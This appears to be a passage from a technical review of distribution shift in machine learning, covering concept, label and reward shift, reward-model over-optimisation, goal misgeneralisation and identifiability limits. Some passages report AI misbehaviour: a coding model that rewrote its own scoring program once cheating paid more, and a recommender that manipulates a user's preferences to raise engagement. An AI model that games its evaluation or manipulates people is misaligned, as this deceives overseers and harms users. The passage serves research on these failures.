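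The result may not carry over to images and text. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of the changes in their tabular data, since a few census columns leave out much of what determines a person's income. A photograph, by contrast, usually contains everything a person needs to label it.

To test the explanation on the income model, they first looked for the people for whom the relation between inputs and income had changed most. They trained one model on California and another on Puerto Rico, both weighted towards the shared distribution, and fitted a small decision tree to predict where the two disagreed. The tree identified college-educated people in fields such as management, law and education. This suggested that language might matter, so they added each person's proficiency in English to the data. The performance drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the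 same variable gave no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota. A missing variable is worth adding only if it differs between the source and the particular target.

Collecting labels from the group that the tree had found also helped. Adding 250 examples from Puerto Rico to the training data improved accuracy more when they came from this group than when they were chosen at random.

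### Faults in the data pipeline

Sometimes the software that records the inputs is at fault, and neither the people nor the true relation has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. The model's inputs include each user's recent listening, which the software gets by joining two tables. If the join fails for some users, the software fills in zero.

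Suppose 10% of users are truly inactive and 60% of them leave, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then the join fails for half of all users. The share with zero recorded activity jumps from 10% to 55%, and only 19% of this larger group leave. By the formula, this is a severe concept shift, because the same recorded input now goes with a very different outcome. But no user's behaviour has changed, and the overall rate of leaving is still 15%. Importance weighting would treat the extra zeros as truly inactive users and predict a rate of 37.5%. Retraining might partly adapt the model to the broken data, but repairing the join would restore the lost information.

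Leest and colleagues simulated both kinds of change using real subscription data, and tried to estimate a model's F1 score without labels from the target. The F1 score combines precision with recall and runs from 0 to 1. Optimal transport, one of the methods they compared, matches target inputs to source inputs and assumes that the labels carry over unchanged. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

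| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half of users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works for one cause and is worse than doing nothing for the other. The first column also shows the average size of the real change in F1. This change is smallest when both causes are present, so their effects must have partly cancelled out.

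Leest and colleagues imitate known faults on labelled source data, for instance by deleting the same share of values, and then reweight the data using only variables that the fault did not affect. Across 12 public datasets with simulated missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for ordinary importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. However, assuming no change was slightly better for estimating the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing values. The main experiments also assume that engineers have already identified every fault, which is often the hard part.

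In a simulated 12-week deployment with five faults, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. One failed join affected a substantial share of users in week 6, but fixing it would have helped little. A change in how the software coded payment methods did more damage. In week 12, correcting an out-of-date activity record would have lowered the F1 score.

### When the labels themselves change

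Labels are measurements too. A music service might use "cancelled within 30 days" to stand for "unhappy with the service", and a new cancellation page could change how well the one represents the other. The model's measured error would then rise or fall even if it predicted unhappiness exactly as well as before. (Reward signals have the same weakness.)

In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) define "supervision drift" as a change between contexts in P(Y|X), where Y is an indirect label. They looked for it in experiments with CRISPR-Cas13d, a molecular tool that targets RNA. Nobody had measured directly how well the tool worked, so they built a stand-in label for about 252,000 RNA transcripts from the difference between measurements on day 7 and day 2. The inputs were a transcript's abundance and its rank within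 the sample. Models learned from one set of measurements and then made predictions from another, with the same labels for both.

The table gives the results for ridge regression, a form of linear regression. An R² below zero means the model did worse than always guessing the average, and ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. The stricter labels come from a second test, which used separate transcripts for building the labels and for evaluation.

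| Training data → test data | R² | ρ | R², stricter labels | ρ, stricter labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cell line, same day | 0.356 | 0.442 | 0.051 | 0.205 |
| Other cell line → this one, same day | 0.331 | 0.399 | −0.227 | −0.205 |
| Day 2 → day 7, same cell line | −0.145 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.064 |

Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the relation between inputs and outputs is fairly stable between cell lines but breaks down over time, and that this pattern holds with stricter labels. The second half of the table does not support this conclusion, because with stricter labels the move between cell lines is the worst case, and little predictive power remains even without a shift.

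The design also has deeper problems. The labels are calculated partly by subtracting the day 2 measurement, so arithmetic alone is likely to produce some negative correlation between them and the day 2 inputs. Because the labels stay fixed while the inputs vary, the experiment cannot show that the labelling process changed. A change in laboratory method may also explain at least part of the failure over time more simply than a change in biology. According to the entries for the original datasets, both day 2 samples come from sequencing messenger RNA, while the day 7 sample comes from sequencing total RNA.

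## Changes in rewards

An agent's actions affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier's predictions usually don't. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions of a warehouse robot, its load and nearby people. The agent receives an observation of that state, perhaps a camera image, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a number called the reward measures how good the step was. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to increase the return, the sum of the rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor γ per step of delay.

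### Five places where a change can start

Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, listed what could go wrong for a warehouse vehicle, from noisy sensors to a new layout or an unusual starting position. They traced each hazard to one or two parts of the standard mathematical description of an agent's task. Wibowo and colleagues start instead from the probability of everything that happens in one step, which they split into five factors:

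p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s,o) p(s′|s,a) p(r|s,a,s′)

Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward.

| Component | Factor | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | p(s), at the start of an episode | The robot starts from a different door |
| Observation | p(o\|s) | Its camera slips out of position |
| Policy implementation | p(a\|s,o) | Engineers round the network's numbers to save memory |
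| Transitions | p(s′\|s,a) | A polished floor makes the wheels slip |
| Reward | p(r\|s,a,s′) | The operator doubles the penalty for a dropped box |

Reward shift is a change in the last factor. It is the counterpart of concept shift, with the state, action and next state as the input and the reward as the output. A fall in the agent's average reward is not enough to show reward shift. The robot may drop more boxes on the polished floor and receive less reward, even though the penalty for each dropped box is unchanged.

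As with concept shift, whether a change counts as a reward shift depends on what the input includes. If the operator has always paid more for night deliveries but the state does not include the time of day, nightfall will look like a reward shift.

Learning does not count as a shift under this definition. When an algorithm updates the policy, the agent visits different states and collects different data, but the five mechanisms that produce the data stay the same. Wibowo and colleagues also give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The obstacles' positions change, but this is not a shift unless the rule changes.

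### Two changes that hide each other

Changes in different components cannot cancel out in the full distribution of states, observations, actions and rewards, but an agent sees only part of that distribution. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Then the probability of starting on the left falls to 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored.

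| True position and observation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Left, looks like left | 0.7 | 0 |
| Right, looks like right | 0.3 | 0 |
| Right, looks like left | 0 | 0.7 |
| Left, looks like right | 0 | 0.3 |

The camera shows "left" 70% of the time both before and after the change, so a monitor that compared only the first images would find no difference. Yet the observation is now wrong every time. If the agent's task is to reach the middle, a policy that moves right whenever it sees "left" will always move away from the goal. The agent's movement can reveal the problem, because the image now changes in the opposite direction from before.

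### Experiments that change one component at a time

Wibowo and colleagues compare several components using results from *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well agents cope with disturbances. In the HalfCheetah task, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. A policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, had an average return of 5751 without disturbance. The table shows the effect of adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 or 0.15.

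| Noise added to | When | Return, noise 0.10 | Return, noise 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Testing | 901 | 616 |
| Actions | Testing | 3790 | 3072 |
| Rewards | Training only | 6812 | 6351 |

The first two rows show what happens to a policy that learned without noise and then meets it. Observation noise did far more damage than action noise, though the same standard deviation does not necessarily mean an equally strong disturbance. (Wibowo and colleagues count action noise as a change in transitions, because it enters after the policy has chosen an action.)

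Unlike the other rows, the reward row compares policies trained on noisy rewards with one trained on clean rewards, all tested without noise. We would have learned little from adding reward noise during testing. Fixed policies like these do not take the reward as an input, so the noise would have changed their scores but not their actions.

The reward noise also averages to zero. It changes the distribution of rewards, so it is a reward shift by definition, but every policy's expected return stays the same. The gains of 18% and 10% may mean that the noise helped learning, or they may be chance, since the benchmark used only three random seeds for single-agent tasks. The benchmark's description of this experiment also gives conflicting noise levels. These figures are therefore not evidence that agents are robust to reward shift.

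The best method can depend on which component changes. Wibowo and colleagues compared methods for learning from images on simulated robot-hand tasks. One method, PIE-G, succeeded about 86% of the time in its training conditions, 60% after severe colour changes and 16% after severe changes of camera view. For another method, SGQN, the figures were about 89%, 32% and 51%. The training figures are estimates read from published graphs, but the reversal in which method did better is much too large to be explained by errors in those estimates.

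Wibowo and colleagues changed all five components within one task, a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. They trained agents for 400 episodes with PPO and two other standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, and introduced a single change after episode 250, after which the agents kept learning. Depending on the condition, the agent started from another side of the grid, its view shifted by one cell in each direction, its action scores were rounded, the obstacles began to move, or the rewards changed. The table gives the average success rate over the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.

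| Condition | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Initial state changed | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Observation changed | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| Policy implementation changed | 87% | 82% | 81% |
| Transitions changed | 80% | 59% | 46% |
| Reward changed | 75% | 63% | 68% |

Moving obstacles harmed PPO the most and DQN the second least. A displaced view harmed DQN the most, while PPO declined only slightly and then recovered. The figures are averages of five runs that varied widely, and Wibowo and colleagues warn that several differences between the algorithms are small compared with that variation.

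Comparing each figure with the top row also understates the harm, because the agents would have kept improving without a change. DQN's overall averages imply that it would have succeeded in about 99% of the last 150 episodes. The reward change therefore lowered its success rate by about 25 percentage points, not 21.

In the reward condition, the agent at first lost 0.0001 for each move and 10 for hitting an obstacle, and gained 10 for reaching the target. Afterwards, the three values were 0.1, 1 and 1. This change is also odd because, if reaching the target ends the episode, the best plan still seems to be to take the shortest route and avoid the obstacles. A fixed policy would have kept its success rate.

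So the decline probably comes from learning itself. Estimates fitted to rewards of around 10 have to adjust to rewards of around 1, and DQN also trains on stored experience, which would mix old and new rewards for a while. Wibowo and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the learning algorithm can make a reward shift harmful even when the agent already behaves optimally.

### Reward changes that leave the best policy alone

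Some changes to a reward function never alter which policies are best. The simplest is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state and adds the discounted change in potential to each reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode, the added terms are

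[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the next negative one. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, because any final term either shrinks to zero through discounting or belongs to a terminal state, where the potential must be zero. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

An engineer could give a delivery robot one point for every metre it moves towards its destination and take one away for every metre it moves back. Ignoring discounting, this is potential shaping, with minus the distance to the destination as the potential, so a robot that goes round in circles gains nothing. Without the penalty for moving back, every circle would earn points, and circling forever could earn more than delivering.

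A constant bonus for every step is harmless only if the task never ends. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a robot can deliver a box at once, which earns 10 and ends the task. A bonus of 0.2 per step raises the return from immediate delivery to 10.2, but a robot that never delivers collects 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20, so never delivering is now the better policy. In an endless task, the bonus would add 20 to the return of every policy and leave their ranking unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) accounts for this difference in its definition of potential shaping. The bonus corresponds to a constant potential of −20, which the definition forbids at terminal states.

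A constant cost per step can create the opposite problem. In the grid experiment, an agent that hits an obstacle stays where it is. If a collision ended the episode instead, and rewards were not discounted, the agent would earn 1 − 3 = −2 under the new rewards for reaching a target 30 steps away. It would earn −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 for hitting an obstacle five steps away, so its best policy would be to crash.

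If all rewards shrink to a tenth of their size, so does the return, and an alarm based on the return would go off even though the policy is no worse. A safer measure of harm is the difference in return between the best policy and the deployed one, divided by the difference between the best and worst policies. Positive rescaling and potential shaping leave this ratio unchanged. However, the best and worst policies under the new reward are often unknown.

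### Rewards that agree until the dynamics change

Potential shaping and positive rescaling of the reward function preserve the best policies whatever the transition probabilities are. Other changes to the reward function preserve them only under particular transition probabilities. This matters when developers infer a reward function from human behaviour in one environment and then use it in another.

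Skalse and colleagues study changes that raise an action's reward for some outcomes and lower it for others without changing the expected reward. For example, a robot might choose between a corridor that is clear half the time and a detour that always gives a reward of 4.

| Reward function | Corridor clear | Corridor blocked | Expected reward, clear 50% of the time | Expected reward, clear 90% of the time |
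|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

When the corridor is clear half the time, it is better than the detour under both functions, so no demonstration of the best policy could show which function the demonstrator had in mind. After a repair keeps the corridor clear 90% of the time, it is still better under the first function, but the detour is better under the second.

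Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward function and any two sets of transition probabilities, there is a second reward function with the same expected rewards under the old probabilities but any chosen expected rewards under the new ones, for every state and action where the probabilities differ. If such functions cannot be told apart using the learning data, the data guarantee nothing about the learned reward for those states and actions under the new probabilities.

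The theorem puts no limit on how extreme the second function may be. If the corridor's chance of being clear rises only from 50% to 51%, an equivalent function that moves the expected reward from 5 to 9 needs rewards of 205 and −195. If all rewards must lie between 0 and 10, the expected reward can move by at most 0.1. A small change in dynamics is therefore less dangerous than the theorem may suggest, if there is good reason to rule out extreme rewards. The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state.

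The type of data matters too. Skalse and colleagues show that, in theory, unlimited comparisons between short pieces of behaviour can identify the reward for every possible transition, if the people comparing them err in a particular, known way. The reward for transitions that were impossible in the old environment would still be unknown, and some of these may be possible in the new one, which is the equivalent of support mismatch for rewards.

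### Four problems with one name

So far, "reward shift" has meant a change in the true reward for the same state, action and next state. People also use the phrase, or similar ones, when that reward stays the same.

| What happened | Does the true reward for the same step change? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences changed | Yes | A user who wanted only healthy food now wants fast food |
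| A reward model met unfamiliar inputs | No | A new style of answer gets scores that are too high |
| The concept behind the reward broke down | Someone has to decide | "Prevent deaths" after surgeons learn to stop and restart hearts |
| The agent had learned a proxy | No | A game agent runs past the coin it was trained to collect |

New data about what people want may help when the reward no longer matches their preferences, but it would not necessarily repair an agent that had learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

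### Preferences that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Learning her preferences more accurately would not settle which request the assistant should follow.

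In their formal model, the reward R_θ depends on θ, the person's current cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. If no single policy is best under every θ that could arise, they call the problem "normatively ambiguous".

Suppose an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, he would value a step on which it shows them at −100. After that step he is a conspiracy theorist and values each further one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each made according to his preferences at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps brings −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and every extra step adds another 100. For any period longer than two steps, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender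 systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement have an objective close to this one.

Judging everything by the person's initial preferences removes this incentive, but if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable option.

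Including θ in the state lets one fixed reward function cover all of Bob's preferences, so formally there is no reward shift. Carroll and colleagues point out that this leaves open which θ should count. The same difficulty affects any attempt to call a preference change harmful or benign, because risk is an expected loss, and what counts as a loss differs between the old and new preferences.

When nobody doubts that the latest preferences should count, the main problem is outdated data. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that gives exponentially less weight to older preference data. As preferences drift, the method's shortfall stays within a proven bound, while standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on people's choices between answers, gets worse. But giving more weight to recent data favours the person's present preferences over their earlier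 ones. In Bob's case, the recent data would come from a person the system had already influenced.

### Reward models and unfamiliar answers

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers in place of a person. They collect answers from an early version of the language model, get judgements of their quality and fit the reward model to those judgements. Then they train the language model to earn high scores. As it improves, its answers become less and less like those the reward model was fitted to. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the resulting over-optimisation as a form of distribution shift.

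For the reward model, this is covariate shift, because the mix of answers changes while the true quality of a given answer stays the same. The direction of the change is unusual because training favours high-scoring answers, whether they deserve their scores or the reward model has overrated them.

A common form of training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, with a penalty of strength β. The best policy under that objective has a simple form, which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) connects to importance weighting:

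new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score/β)

Suppose 99% of the early policy's answers are ordinary, with a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% are worthless, with a true reward of 0, but contain some feature that leads the reward model to give them a score of 5.

| Policy | Share of worthless answers | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
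| Before training | 1% | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| Trained with β = 1 | 36% | 2.42 | 0.64 |
| Trained with β = 0.5 | 97% | 4.87 | 0.03 |

The reward model looks almost perfect on the early policy's answers. In the last row, its average score more than quadruples after training, while the true reward falls almost to zero. Multiplying every score by a positive constant does not change which policy earns the most reward, but it can do great damage when training includes a penalty weighted by β, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

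*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* retrains the reward model during policy training and weights each old answer by how much more likely the current policy is to write it. Retraining once every few updates was enough to clearly outperform standard methods in summarisation and chatbot tasks. Importance weighting still has its usual limits. In the example with β = 1, the worthless answers would get a weight of about 36, and the effective sample size would fall to 8% of the original. Weighting could not help at all if the early policy never wrote such answers.

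A reward model may also face inputs unlike its training data when the environment changes. *GIFT* (2026) considers robots that learn a reward from human input and then encounter new objects or layouts, where the learned reward may be arbitrary or misleading.

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a bad score, however. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports on training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key that the judge never saw. Throughout the 100 training steps, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, and the policy did not learn to inflate it. The training was short and used one small policy, on questions with definite answers. It shows that a reward model can keep working as the policy changes, but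 a stronger policy, or one trained for longer, could still learn to exploit the model's errors.

A model may not exploit a shortcut until later in training because the shortcut is too difficult at first. *Controllable AI* describes a coding experiment in which the model could rewrite the program that scored its work. Its early attempts failed, and it went back to solving the tasks. It returned to cheating later, when the shortcut earned more reward than further improvement. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy can limit such changes but does not fix the reward. For this reason, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends judging the policy with independent tests as well as with the reward model used to train it. Developers can also train reward models to ignore features unrelated to quality.

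### Concepts that stop being well defined

A reward function relies on concepts, and most concepts are bundles of features that usually occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and nearly always came with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Modern surgery can stop the heart without causing the other two, so a police AI trained on the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

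Franklin and colleagues use "model splintering" to mean that conditions have changed so much that previously valid concepts no longer are. "Value splintering" is the same problem in a reward, goal or preference. Formally, several reward functions agree on every case in the source but disagree in the target. For example, one might penalise stopped hearts and another dead brains, and the source data would give no reason to prefer either.

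In response, they propose "concept extrapolation", which extends a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They argue that this will require continual learning, with retraining on new data during deployment.

But their examples seem to include two different problems. In one, a classifier learns to tell wolves from foxes using photographs of wolves on snow and foxes on grass, and ends up distinguishing white backgrounds from green ones. People know that a wolf on grass is a wolf, so more labelled photographs would solve the problem. In the other, medicine first made it possible for a stopped heart and a dead brain to occur separately, and people had to decide what "death" should mean. Until they did, nobody could have labelled the new cases correctly, and retraining could at best have taught a model whichever definition the labellers happened to use.

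The wolf problem is an ordinary failure to generalise, and an error rate can measure it. The death problem is harder to fit into the definition of a harmful shift, which assumes that every case has a correct loss. A developer can still detect when plausible reward functions begin to conflict, and can make the system act cautiously or ask for help until someone resolves the question.

### Goal misgeneralisation

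An agent can also pursue the wrong goal even when its reward was correct throughout. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward, so the reward could not favour the intended goal of getting the coin.

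In the five-part scheme, moving the coin is a change in the initial state, because the game places the coin when a level starts. The reward for touching it is the same as before. The far-right position resembles a spurious feature in a classifier because it predicted the reward in training but not afterwards.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a loss of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states. They define it formally as behaviour that earns low reward in the new environment and is better explained by the pursuit of some goal than by a fixed rule for choosing actions. On a small grid, this test correctly separated a policy that went to the target's old location from one that had memorised a route.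 They admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Other games produced other proxies:

- An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests and trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half.

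The yellow gem is the weakest evidence of a wrong goal among these examples. Nothing in training implied that shape mattered more than colour, so the choice is a mistake only relative to what the experimenters intended.

Even describing the learned goal can be difficult, because parts of the same system can reflect different goals. PPO trains a policy together with a second network that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, that network gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the policy went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, because it had learned to move right.

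More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. In the maze, however, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear over a fairly large area during training. Developers also need to know which features to vary, and in CoinRun this is easy to see only after the agent has failed.

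Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the problem in *CoinRun* through concept extrapolation. Their algorithm uses new levels, without their rewards, to produce two candidate reward functions that both fit the training data. One corresponded to going right and the other to getting the coin. Either a "prudent" agent then maximises the average of the two, or a person chooses between them by looking at one picture for each.

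| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule: always move right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Prudent agent | 65.4% |
| Agent with one human choice | 71.7% |

The first row is the baseline for the others, because an agent that ignores the coin often hits it by accident. Standard training beat that baseline by only 3.6 points, and one human choice raised the advantage to 16.2 points. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

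Armstrong and colleagues say that their agent used no new reward information in the new environment. That is true of the prudent agent, but when a person chooses between two reward functions, that choice supplies the missing information. The new agents could also explore and train on the changed levels, which the standard agent could not. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper tests it on only one game. Still, the experiment usefully separates finding where the two goals diverge, which unlabelled data helped to do, from deciding which goal is right, which required a person.

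## Why unlabelled data cannot show whether a shift matters

Anyone who wants to measure a deployed classifier's error rate usually has plenty of new inputs, but the correct outputs may arrive months later or never. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labelled data from the original distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new one do not determine the error on the new distribution without an assumption about the shift.

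### One change in the inputs, two error rates

Suppose a disease affects 50% of a clinic's patients. A sign such as a rash appears in 90% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without it, and a model diagnoses the disease whenever the sign is present. The model misses 10% of the sick and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy, so its error rate is 20%. Overall, 60% of patients have the sign. A second clinic then adopts the model. Only 42% of its patients have the sign, and nobody yet knows which of them have the disease.

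If this is covariate shift, patients with the sign are as likely to be ill as before, and so are patients without it. In the source data, 75% of patients with the sign and 12.5% of those without it were ill. The new error rate is therefore 0.42 × 0.25 + 0.58 × 0.125 = 17.75%.

If the change is label shift, the sign is still present in 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, but the share of patients who are sick, q, has changed. The sign is now present in 42% of all patients, so 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.42, which gives q = 20%. The new error rate is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 26%.

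| | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the sign | 60% | 42% | 42% |
| Patients who are ill | 50% | 38.75% | 20% |
| Share ill among those with the sign | 75% | 75% | 43% |
| Share ill among those without it | 12.5% | 12.5% | 3.4% |
| Model's error rate | 20% | 17.75% | 26% |

With a tolerance of five percentage points, the shift in the last column is harmful, while in the column before it the model has improved. The model's inputs, predictions and confidence scores are the same in both cases. Data from a million more unlabelled patients would only make the estimate of the 42% more precise. The best response also differs between the two cases. Under label shift, most patients with the sign are healthy, so a model that called everyone healthy would have an error rate of 20%, which is lower than the current model's.

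The two changes can also happen together. Tasche (2026) studies such combinations in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* and notes that the target inputs do not determine which combination occurred. In the clinic, any combination multiplies every patient's odds of illness by the same factor k. Covariate shift is k = 1 and label shift is k = 1/4, but every other positive k also fits the observed 42%. The error rate could be anything from about 17.6% to just under 58%. Without any assumption about the shift, it could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the patients with the sign might be exactly the sick ones or exactly the healthy ones.

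### The identifiability theorem

The theorem of Garg and colleagues assumes that the source distribution P_S(X,Y) and the target input distribution P_T(X) are known exactly, so it holds even with unlimited labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Each assumption about the shift rules out some candidates for P_T(Y|X), the distribution of labels given inputs in the target data. The target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable, meaning it can be determined from the available information, if and only if a single candidate remains.

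If only one candidate remains, we can calculate the error directly. Suppose instead that two candidates, P and P′, remain and that they disagree about some inputs that occur in the target. With two classes, we can build a classifier that predicts "healthy" wherever P gives illness a higher probability than P′ does, and "ill" wherever P gives it a lower one. This classifier is wrong more often under P than under P′ at each of those inputs, and equally often where the two agree, so its total error is higher under P. The available data are the same in both cases, so no method can return the right error in both.

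In the clinic, patients are more likely to be ill under covariate shift than under label shift, whether or not they have the sign. The recipe therefore gives a classifier that labels everyone healthy, and its error rate is 38.75% under covariate shift and 20% under label shift.

No single estimator is right for every kind of shift. An estimator that correctly returns 17.75% under covariate shift must also return 17.75% under label shift, where the true value is 26%, because it receives the same data in both cases.

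Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves of equal width. They state that every classifier's error under covariate shift differs from its error under label shift. This claim is too strong, and seems to come from a sign error in their derivation. If the classes are equally common in the source, a classifier that splits the inputs at the midpoint has the same error under either assumption. The corollary still holds, because it requires only one classifier whose errors differ.

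The word "arbitrary" in the theorem matters because we can sometimes know one particular model's error without knowing P_T(Y|X). For example, if a disease registry shows that 20% of the new clinic's patients are ill, a model that calls everyone healthy has a 20% error rate, regardless of which patients are ill.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change while the distribution of inputs stays the same. A monitor that sees only the inputs cannot detect this because, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains, any statistic computed from the inputs alone also keeps the same distribution. In the paper's tests of such shifts, every proxy metric showed exactly zero change.

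### Prediction sets and the choice of features

A cautious system could list several possible labels instead of choosing one. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) require the list to include the true label at least, say, 90% of the time for every class separately. Listing every label always meets this requirement but is useless, so the difficulty is keeping the lists short.

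Under label shift in the clinic, a rule that lists "ill" for every patient with the sign covers exactly 90% of the sick. Under covariate shift, only 81% of the sick have the sign, so to cover 90% the rule must also list "ill" for about 47% of patients without it. A rule that works in both cases must therefore list "ill" for at least 69% of all patients, although 42% would be enough under label shift. Han and colleagues prove more generally that when the shift is unrestricted, two target distributions can match all the available data and still need different thresholds for listing a class. They show that any rule valid for both, even a randomised one, produces longer lists than necessary for one of them.

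They also used source labels to set thresholds, testing both a single threshold for all classes and a separate one for each class. The table shows average coverage for the worst-covered tenth of classes, and the goal was 90%.

| Shift | Coverage, shared | Coverage, separate | Labels per list, shared | Labels per list, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of actions by new people | 73.5% | 81.0% | 3.85 | 4.74 |
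| Corrupted photographs | 56.4% | 70.6% | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Recordings of actions from another dataset | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| From sketches to photographs | 86.9% | 78.0% | 4.88 | 13.93 |

Separate thresholds helped in the first two cases and made almost no difference in the third. In the fourth, they lowered coverage and nearly tripled the length of the lists. It was impossible to predict which would happen from the source thresholds alone. Han and colleagues rightly say that this is consistent with their theorem but does not prove it.

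The same gap affects the choice of features. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) assumes, much as invariance methods do, that at least one of the available representations of the input works for both source and target. Even then, it may be impossible to tell from the data which one does.

Suppose that in one hospital (the source), every sick patient's X-ray shows a shadow on the lung and comes from a portable scanner, while every healthy patient's X-ray shows no shadow and comes from a fixed scanner. In the next hospital (the target), some X-rays with shadows come from a fixed scanner, and some portable scans show no shadow. A model could use either the shadow or the scanner type to classify the source perfectly, and both features take only familiar values in the target, so unlabelled data cannot show which one to use. If the target hospital used a third type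 of scanner instead, unlabelled data would be enough to reject scanner type as a feature under Bhattacharjee and colleagues' requirement that target inputs resemble source inputs in the chosen representation.

Unlabelled target data are enough to ensure that a learning method works on the target only if every representation that is accurate on the source and makes the source and target look alike also gives the right labels in the target. Otherwise, for any learning method, there is a way to label the target that fits everything the method has seen and makes it fail.

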